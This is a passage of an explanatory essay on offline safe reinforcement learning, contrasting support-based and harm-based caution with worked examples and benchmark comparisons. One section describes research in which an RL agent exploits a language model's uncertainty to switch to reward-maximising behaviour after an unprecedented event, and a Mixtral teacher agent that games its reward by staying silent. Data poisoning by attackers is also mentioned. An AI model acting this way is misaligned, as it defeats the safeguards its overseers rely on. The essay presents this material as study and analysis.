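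The resampling also shows that the conservative penalty reflects little medical knowledge. The rarest option appeared in roughly 130 visits, or 0.01 per cent of the total, and the most aggressive resampling multiplied the frequency of rare options by up to 776. This made CQL less conservative about those options, as Nambiar and colleagues intended, but copying a visit 776 times adds no information about whether the treatment is safe.

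The same study found a weaker pattern in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The most common treatment in those records was the lowest dose range of both fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Resampling raised CQL's estimated return from 0.175 to 0.210, with standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.035, so the improvement could easily be noise.

An agent may recommend mild treatment for reasons other than conservatism. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) traced a bias against aggressive treatment to confounding. The sickest patients receive the most treatment and are also the most likely to die, so the treatment can look harmful in the records, and making the agent less pessimistic would not correct that mistake.

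Stronger conservatism does not always bring an agent closer to current practice. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) adds to IQL a penalty for distance from the recorded data. It reports that ordinary IQL collapsed to behaviour cloning, while the more conservative version improved on behaviour cloning. Preventing errors outside the data can leave an agent freer to choose among the actions inside it, which helps if the better treatment is reasonably common in the records.

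### Biases that new labels may not correct

Li and colleagues warn that a dataset's bias may conflict with what its user wants, and that even the right reward would then fail to produce the right behaviour. They give gender and racial bias as examples and say that relabelling the data with a different reward cannot easily correct them. This follows from the same property that lets a hopper stay upright when its reward labels are reversed.

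Suppose a bank trains an agent on its past loan decisions, and the records for one neighbourhood contain 100 refusals and one approval. The agent keeps refusing applicants from that neighbourhood even if the bank labels every refusal 0 and the approval 1, as in the two-action bandit with the same counts. It would approve similar applicants from another neighbourhood if the records there contained plenty of approvals that went well.

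Relabelling can still work. With two approvals in the records, both labelled 1, the lower bound for approving rises to about −0.047, above the −0.148 for refusing, and the agent approves. Two labels are very little evidence for that decision, and if the labels were more realistic, with some loans going unpaid, it would take more approvals to change what the agent does. Still, the example suggests that Li and colleagues' warning applies mainly where past decisions excluded an option almost completely. Where the records contain many examples of both decisions, the labels can matter a lot, as they did for the halfcheetah.

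Li and colleagues offer this as a warning and did not test it on data about people. They recommend thinking more carefully about how to collect data. For the bank, that would mean lending to some people it used to refuse. The bank would have to decide to do this, since an offline algorithm can't make new loans.

Data can also be biased on purpose. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which an attacker can alter some of the recorded trajectories. Such an attacker could place harmful behaviour inside the data's support.

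### When conditions change

The guarantee about staying within the data assumes that actions have the same effects after training as they did in the recordings. A change in the environment can break this assumption even if the robot still chooses only recorded actions.

Suppose cleaners polish the corridor floor, and a robot that chooses to stay now has a 2 per cent chance at each step of sliding to the top of the stairs. Over 100 steps, the chance of ending up there at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The robot still has the same policy that made it look safe before. It would need new recordings to learn that staying has become risky.

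Once the robot has slid to B, pessimism does little to help it. No action at B appears in the data, so all of them may have value estimates near the minimum, and small errors in the network determine which is highest. One of those actions might take the robot back to the corridor, but nothing in the data identifies it. Li and colleagues' guarantee limits the chance of leaving the support for the first time, but does not limit what the agent does afterwards. A person pushing the robot onto the step would have the same effect as the polished floor.

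A change can also make the robot's behavior harmful while its sensor readings still match its data. If a nursery opens along the corridor and the robot's sensors can't distinguish a toddler from a waste bin, every state looks like those in the recordings. The robot drives past at its usual speed, even though doing so is no longer harmless.

### Mistaking what the data contain

In the examples so far, the algorithm could determine which actions the data cover. Where states rarely recur exactly, it can't do this by counting records and has to estimate whether a situation is similar enough to a recorded one.

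Wanjari's method converts each state-action pair into a list of numbers called an embedding, then measures its distance to its nearest neighbours in the data. The result depends on the embedding. Two patients might be close together on 40 measurements and differ only in a drug allergy, which matters more than the rest.

Other methods, such as CQL, never estimate the support explicitly. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that CQL's learned policy may still give high values to state-action pairs with weak support in the data. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) points out that CQL suppresses only unfamiliar actions, and proposes a method that also restricts which states the agent may enter and adds explicit safety costs.

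*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a related problem in training language models. Developers often start with a base model that has learned to imitate human text, then train it to earn rewards while penalising it for departing too far from the base model. The agent produces new text as it trains, so this isn't strictly offline learning. But the penalty is similarly meant to keep the agent near behaviour that people trust, and it relies on a learned model of that behaviour.

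The penalty uses the KL divergence, measured here in nats, which is how much evidence an observer would gain, on average, that the agent and not the base model had chosen the actions. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can do something in every episode that the base model would do in about one episode in 22,000 (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026).

Keeping a policy close to the base model is safe enough if the base model gives essentially no probability to anything harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator can't do that in a new situation, because it has no data on what people do there and has to leave some probability for many actions they would never take. The constraint is therefore weakest in the situations that the data cover least.

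Their main theorem makes this precise for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any explanation of how the trusted people behave, written as a program.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to earning as much reward as possible.
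3. Both programs fit the data equally well, because the event has not yet happened. The second is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the reward and the switch.
4. If that code is 20 bits long, the imitator has to give the second program at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the weight of the first.
5. An agent can then wait for the event and follow the second program. This costs it at most about 14 nats over its whole life, however long that is.

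More training data would not shorten the description of the switch. It would only rule out events that have already occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that simple unprecedented events run out extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model close to the state of the art in 2024, both as the base model and to play a student. The agent played a teacher and received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and the reward model scored each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying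 silent used almost none of the budget.

With 10 nats the agent did this less consistently. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats away from the human behaviour the model was supposed to represent. Another language model compared transcripts in pairs and picked the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time.

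A silent teacher is a mild failure, and the theorem concerns an idealised imitator that nobody could build. The experiment also does not test one step of the argument, that the policies earning the most reward are generally simple. It does support the narrower claim that an agent can exploit a model's uncertainty about what people would do.

The result doesn't carry over directly to algorithms such as ATAC. When data on an action is missing, they lower the action's value, while an ordinary imitator still gives it some probability. The remedy Cohen and colleagues propose is itself a form of pessimism. Their imitator considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models put the chance of braking at 0.70, 0.75 and 0.98, and the chance of swerving at 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02, the imitator brakes with probability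 0.70, swerves with probability 0.02, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.28.

If the true model is among those considered, staying close to this imitator means staying at least as close to the trusted person. Cohen and colleagues have not tested the imitator in experiments, because nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. They accept that its need for help is a drawback, though it should need help less often over time. The method rules out only what the trusted people would never do, so it offers no protection against harm that those people themselves cause.

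### Where staying close to the data is a good rule

Avoiding actions the data do not cover can still be a good way to avoid harm. How well this works depends on what fraction of harmful actions are missing from the data and what fraction of the missing actions are harmful.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 possible actions appear in the data. Of those 900, 9 are harmful, as are 60 of the 100 unrecorded actions. Avoiding every unrecorded action prevents 60 of the 69 harmful actions and rules out 40 harmless ones. If instead 300 of the recorded actions and 10 of the unrecorded ones are harmful, the same rule prevents only 10 of the 310 harmful actions and rules out 90 harmless ones.

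The hopper is close to the first case. Most untried combinations of motor commands would make it fall, judging by the untrained hopper's 22-step average, and the recordings of trained hoppers mostly show competent movement. Much of medicine may be similar. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) defends pessimism in healthcare because a treatment may look effective in limited data when it is unproven or unsafe. It also notes that a dataset can contain many poor actions, and pessimism does not remove them.

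The diabetes study offers some direct evidence for the defence. Nambiar and colleagues checked the agents' recommendations against four clinical guidelines, including the age rule and limits on certain drugs for people with weak kidneys. They had not given the agents these guidelines during training. CQL with α at 1.0 followed them in 98.7 to 99.7 per cent of the visits where they applied, close to the doctors' record, while DDQN followed them in 88.1 to 94.3 per cent. The doctors had rarely broken the guidelines, so an agent that stayed close to their decisions rarely broke them either. It would also have avoided other mistakes that the doctors rarely made, including ones that no guideline mentions.

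The study also suggests that some conservatism was unnecessary. With α at 0.1, the agent stepped up treatment far more often but still followed each guideline at least 98.4 per cent of the time. Resampling had a clearer drawback. The resampled agent broke the age rule about five times as often as CQL with α at 1.0, so some of the conservatism it lost had been keeping older patients off a drug that, under the guideline, they should not start.

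## What changes when harm is labelled, and how to test which caution an agent has

The diabetes data had no labels for breaches of clinical guidelines. Offline safe reinforcement learning adds such labels by giving every recorded step a cost as well as a reward. The cost is positive if the step did damage or broke a safety rule. The agent can then use the cost to avoid harmful actions even where the data cover them well.

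### A cost label and a limit

In Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the problem takes this form:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ

R is the total reward in an episode, C is the total cost, and κ is a limit that the user chooses. This is a CMDP, like the one that a pessimistic algorithm implicitly solves, but here the cost depends on what somebody has judged to be damage rather than on which steps the data cover.

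A method can have both constraints at once. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds to the usual limit on cost a separate limit on how far the policy may depart from the behaviour policy. The second limit is there because estimates of both cost and reward can be badly wrong for unrecorded actions.

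In the staircase example with recorded accidents at the top step, B, the discount was 0.9. Going to B was worth −1 and staying in the corridor was worth −10, so the pessimistic robot went to B.

Suppose every step at B has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0. A robot that goes straight to B collects a discounted cost of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while a robot that stays in the corridor collects none. Only staying meets the limit, so the robot stays, even though it loses 9 units of reward. More recordings of accidents at B would make the estimated cost more certain, whereas without the cost label they made the robot more willing to go there.

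Many methods apply the limit by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward and raising λ whenever the estimated cost is above the limit. Going to B is then worth −1 − 9λ, so any λ above 1 keeps the robot in the corridor.

The limit of zero matters a good deal here, because a limit of 1 would allow policies under which people still trip over the robot. The robot could go to B at the start with a probability of one in nine, for an expected cost of exactly 1. It could also wait in the corridor for 21 steps and then go, since discounting would have reduced the cost to about 0.985.

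### Labels do not replace coverage

The two-action example shows why labelling harm as a cost isn't enough on its own. Suppose that A injures a bystander in each of its hundred trials, B has been tried once without injury, and the limit on average cost is 0.5. A careful algorithm subtracts the penalty for thin data from its reward estimates, but it should add the penalty to its cost estimates to guard against underestimating them. The upper bound on average cost is then 1.148 for A and 1.480 for B. Both exceed the limit, so neither action is acceptable.

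B's bound falls to 0.493 after nine injury-free trials, and the agent can then choose B. Until then, the same calculation leads the agent to reject A because of recorded harm (harm-based caution) and B because of missing data (support-based caution).

Keswani and colleagues describe Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) as penalising actions that are unsafe or outside the data. A robot trained with CPQ might therefore refuse to use a harmless door because it does not appear in the data. That refusal would not be a response to harm, even though the data had cost labels.

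### Copying everything or copying only the safe part

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 38 tasks, using the simulators Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym for small robots and vehicles, and MetaDrive for cars. To make the data, they trained agents online under many cost limits, pooled the recordings and thinned out near-duplicates. Because the limits varied, the final set of more than 75,000 recordings includes both careful and reckless behaviour in the same tasks.

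Their simplest comparison needs no new algorithm. They trained one agent to imitate all the recordings for a task, and another to imitate only those whose total cost was within the limit. Rewards run from 0 for the worst recorded episode to 1 for the best. Costs are divided by the limit, so a cost of up to 1 counts as safe.

| Simulator | All data: reward | All data: cost | Safe data: reward | Safe data: cost |
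|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.64 | 3.36 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The clones trained on all the data stayed within the cost limit on 7 of 38 tasks, and the clones trained on only the safe data did so on 31. (The paper says the second group was safe on every task, but its results include a cost of 3.38 on one of them.) Neither kind of clone uses cost labels during training. The labels only determine which recordings the safe-data clones copy, but this selection cut the average cost by about three-quarters, with some loss of reward.

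Several methods that use the labels in training did worse. BCQ-Lag, which combines Batch-Constrained Q-Learning with an adjustable penalty on cost, had an average cost of 3.29 on Safety-Gymnasium, slightly more than the policy cloned from all the data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in estimating cost. In ordinary offline learning, a small error in an estimated value seldom matters much, but near a cost limit it can make a dangerous policy look acceptable, or the reverse.

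CPQ's cost was too high on one Safety-Gymnasium task, at 12.51. On MetaDrive its cost averaged just 0.06, but its reward averaged −0.06. Any negative reward is lower than the worst recorded episode's, so the cars were presumably hardly driving. Low cost alone is a poor measure of success here, much as staying upright was for the hoppers that stood still.

The best of the older methods was probably the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model given targets for both cost and reward. Its average costs on the three simulators were 1.06, 1.04 and 0.80, close to the limit, and it earned more reward than the policies cloned from safe data.

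### Deleting the harmful steps

Li and colleagues used 16 of the Safety-Gymnasium datasets to test their claim that offline learning is safe when its data are safe. They deleted every step with a non-zero cost, then trained unmodified ATAC and PSPI on the remaining steps with the true reward. They compared the results with the benchmark's best specialised method for each task, excluding the clones. The table also includes the clones of safe data. Each cell after the first row gives reward, then cost.

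| | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialised | Safe-data clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within the limit, of 16 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| PointButton2 | 0.14, 0.89 | 0.19, 1.29 | 0.15, 1.51 | 0.16, 1.10 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.50, 0.99 | 0.41, 0.78 | 0.47, 0.78 | 0.24, 0.28 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.40, 2.79 | 0.34, 2.39 | 0.59, 0.69 | 0.41, 0.16 |
| CarCircle2 | 0.64, 5.96 | 0.64, 5.99 | 0.66, 2.53 | 0.54, 3.38 |

ATAC was within the limit on slightly more tasks than the specialised methods, a respectable result for an algorithm that doesn't use cost. Cloning the safe recordings was within the limit on even more tasks, but it often earned less reward.

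Both algorithms did badly on the four circle tasks, with costs between 2.39 and 5.99. Li and colleagues suggest that safe policies are hard to learn from these datasets, since other methods struggled too. That fits CarCircle2 but not PointCircle1, where CDT was within the limit and the clone earned the same reward as ATAC at about a seventeenth of the cost. One possible reason is that cloning used whole recordings, while the other filter deleted single steps, which may leave gaps that no policy can cross without leaving the data. Nobody has separated the effect of the filters from that of the algorithms.

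The limits also differ. Liu and colleagues trained each specialised method for three cost limits, 20, 40 and 80, and averaged the normalised costs. ATAC and PSPI are not trained for a particular limit, so Li and colleagues divided their costs by 34.29. This is the harmonic mean of the three limits, so dividing a cost by it gives the same result as dividing the cost by each limit and averaging. An agent with a normalised cost of 0.94 therefore has an actual cost of about 32, which is over the strictest limit. Of the 15 ATAC and PSPI results that count as safe, only one (ATAC on PointPush1, at about 17) has an actual cost below 20.

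These costs are a more serious problem for the theory than for the comparison. The filtered data contain no costly steps, so an agent that stayed within them would have a cost of about zero. The average cost was 32, so the agent regularly did things that do not appear in the filtered data. Either no policy could stay within those data, or the algorithms were not pessimistic enough to do so.

The way Li and colleagues chose settings probably made this worse. For each task, they tried four degrees of pessimism with three random seeds each, and measured cost and reward in the simulator. They then reported the setting with the highest reward among those within the cost limit. This favours agents that come close to the limit, and seven of ATAC's nine safe results lie between 0.82 and 1.00. Unlike in the D4RL tests, they did not train new agents after choosing the settings. They call the results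 preliminary and think a better filter might improve them.

ATAC receives no cost signal, so the algorithm's own caution is support-based, but the filter used the harm labels. If the labels were moved before filtering, the filter would delete different steps, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid different places. Moving them after filtering would change nothing, so the combination of filter and algorithm responds to harm only through a decision made before training starts. The experiment therefore supports a useful recipe (label the harmful steps, delete them, then train pessimistically) more than it supports the idea that pessimism can do without harm labels.

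### Stronger methods since 2023

Keswani and colleagues tested several newer methods under tighter limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators. Their own method is FOCAL. FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, and LSPC are earlier methods that also learn from cost labels. Each cell in the last three columns gives average reward followed by average cost.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 26 | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
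|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all data | 0 | 0.49, 7.67 | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.40, 3.21 |
| CDT | 10 | 0.61, 3.65 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.25, 1.45 |
| LSPC | 15 | 0.49, 1.29 | 0.43, 0.32 | 0.59, 1.22 |
| FISOR | 26 | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 26 | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 |

FISOR and FOCAL estimate, for each state, whether any policy could avoid every future violation from there, instead of starting from a budget for total cost. A state with no cost scores −1 and a costly one scores 25. The estimate for an action is the worst score that would follow even if the agent behaved as safely as possible afterwards. At the staircase, "go" gets 25 and "stay" gets −1. In principle, how long the robot waits before going makes no difference, so the trick of delaying for 21 steps no longer works.

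FOCAL then trains its policy to increase the estimated reward in states where safety still seems possible, and to reduce the estimated violation in states where one seems unavoidable. In both cases, a second term in the training objective keeps the chosen action close to the recorded one. When the trained agent runs, it generates several candidate actions, discards those it estimates to be unsafe and takes the most rewarding of the rest.

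In states close to danger, FOCAL also draws its candidates from a narrower range, closer to what is typical in the data. The estimate of harm therefore controls how closely the agent keeps to its recordings. This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of caution, since an error in an unfamiliar action does the most damage near a hazard. In a comparison on four tasks, the agent met the limit every time with this adaptive range, and earned at least as much reward as it did with any fixed range that also met the limit.

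The "26 of 26" result is less reassuring than it looks. The scores are averages over three training runs, and on CarGoal2 FOCAL's cost of 0.65 has a standard deviation of 1.10. Three non-negative numbers can have that average and spread only if one is about 1.9, so one of the three agents probably had almost twice the permitted cost. The 26 tasks also leave out the Safety-Gymnasium circle tasks, where ATAC and PSPI did worst. Although FISOR and FOCAL assess individual states, the benchmark scores only average total cost.

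*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the other strong recent result, meeting the cost limit on 35 of 38 tasks. Its method, B2R, discards every recording whose total cost is above the limit, then trains a sequence model to imitate the rest, with a running label for the cost still allowed. If the limit is 10 and a recording has a total cost of 4, B2R adds 6 to each of its labels, so that every recording starts at 10.

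This gives the model many more examples than the few recordings whose cost is close to 10. But all the recordings now start with the same label, so the label can't steer the model towards the safer ones. I suspect much of B2R's safety comes from discarding the unsafe recordings, as it does for the clones of safe data.

These methods are hard to rank because they were tested on different sets of tasks and not always on equal terms. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) points out that LSPC's published training procedure has access to the simulator while the policy trains, which the benchmark doesn't normally assume. Papers do show some agreement about the older methods. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls FISOR the state of the art for strict limits, and *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the earlier methods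 it tested often broke their limits or earned poor returns.

### Five tests for an unknown agent

Suppose a trained delivery robot always takes the south route to the mailroom. The north route is shorter but passes people at open desks. The robot might avoid it because the dataset labels collisions there as harmful, because few recordings cover it, or because collisions slow down deliveries. Someone who has the dataset and can retrain the robot could tell these reasons apart with the following tests.

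| Test | If the caution is support-based | If the caution is harm-based | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on wrong rewards | Still avoids north | Still avoids north | Li and colleagues, without cost labels |
| Move the harm label to the south route | No change | Switches to north | Liu and colleagues, in part |
| Add recordings of collisions on the north route | Starts using north | Still avoids north | Cloning all the data, compared with FISOR and FOCAL |
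| Delete a harmless route from the data | Stops using it | No reason to stop | Liu and colleagues, in part |
| Move the desks to the south route without retraining | No change | Changes only if the signal of harm is current | None of these works |

The first test sets all the robot's reward labels to zero to check whether it avoids the north route because of lost reward. If it starts using the route, it was avoiding it to save time. If it still keeps away, either kind of caution could be responsible. Li and colleagues ran this test on data without cost labels. On Safety-Gymnasium, which has cost labels, they trained only on the true reward. A useful next experiment would be to train FISOR or FOCAL with the rewards reversed and the costs unchanged.

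The most direct counterfactual test is to move the harm label and keep everything else in the data fixed. If the agent then switched to the north route, that would be strong evidence of harm-based caution, but a failure to switch would mean little unless the data covered both routes well. Anyone who filters the data by labelled harm should run the test twice, moving the labels before the filter in one run and after it in the other, to find out which part of the process responds to harm.

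Liu and colleagues came fairly close to this when they studied mislabelled data. They relabelled up to 10 per cent of the high-cost recordings as low-cost, without changing what the robots did. Several methods got worse, and CPQ's cost on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks rose sharply. But they also raised the reward labels on the same recordings, to imitate lucky accidents, so these changes may not have been a response to the harm label. An agent that only maximised reward would have been drawn to those recordings too. Repeating the experiment with the rewards left alone would be easy and much more informative.

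For the third test, the new recordings must show the harm and carry correct cost labels. The two kinds of caution should then produce opposite results, because the recordings both fill a gap in the data and provide evidence of damage. The benchmark results approximate this test. Cloning the full datasets, including the reckless recordings, broke the tighter limits on all 26 tasks, while FISOR and FOCAL learned from the same datasets and met the limit on average on every task. The labels evidently allowed FISOR and FOCAL to avoid the recorded harm rather than copy it.

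A behaviour-cloned agent isn't pessimistic, however, so this doesn't yet test support-based caution. Testing that would require training ATAC on the Safety-Gymnasium data both with and without the steps labelled unsafe, and Li and colleagues report only the version without them. The missing hopper run, with reversed rewards and the recorded falls left in, would also test it.

An engineer can measure how much of an agent's caution is unrelated to harm by deleting recordings of a harmless route from its training data. A robot that stops using a safe courtyard because the recordings of it are gone is showing support-based caution, whatever labels it also has. Most methods combine the two kinds of caution, so the interesting result is how many recordings the engineer can delete before the robot stops using the courtyard. Liu and colleagues did a related experiment, deleting the more rewarding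 of the low-cost recordings. On the Bullet tasks, the agents usually ended up with higher rewards and higher costs, presumably because most of the rewarding behaviour left in the data was also costly. The cost labels did not make up for the missing examples of safe, rewarding behaviour. But deleting whole recordings changes many things at once, and a given action may still appear in the recordings that remain.

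The last test matters most for an agent already in use. If the desks move to the south route overnight, a robot that learned from old cost labels will keep avoiding the north. Its caution was based on harm during training, but the labels are now out of date. FOCAL checks each action for danger as it runs, but it uses an estimate learned from old recordings, so it could recognise the new hazard only if that hazard resembled an old one. To pass, a robot needs current information from a source such as a sensor that detects people or a map that somebody keeps up to date.

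The published experiments provide little evidence about this, because they train and test agents in the same simulated worlds. The robot arms in the Meta-World tests faced new goals, but the definition of failure stayed the same. Liu and colleagues say that better safety measures should cover changes in the environment, among other things.

In all five tests, the experimenter should keep the degree of pessimism fixed while changing the labels or data, for the same reason as in the wrong-reward experiments. The experimenter should record the robot's route as well as its total cost, since a robot that never leaves its charger would also have a cost of zero.
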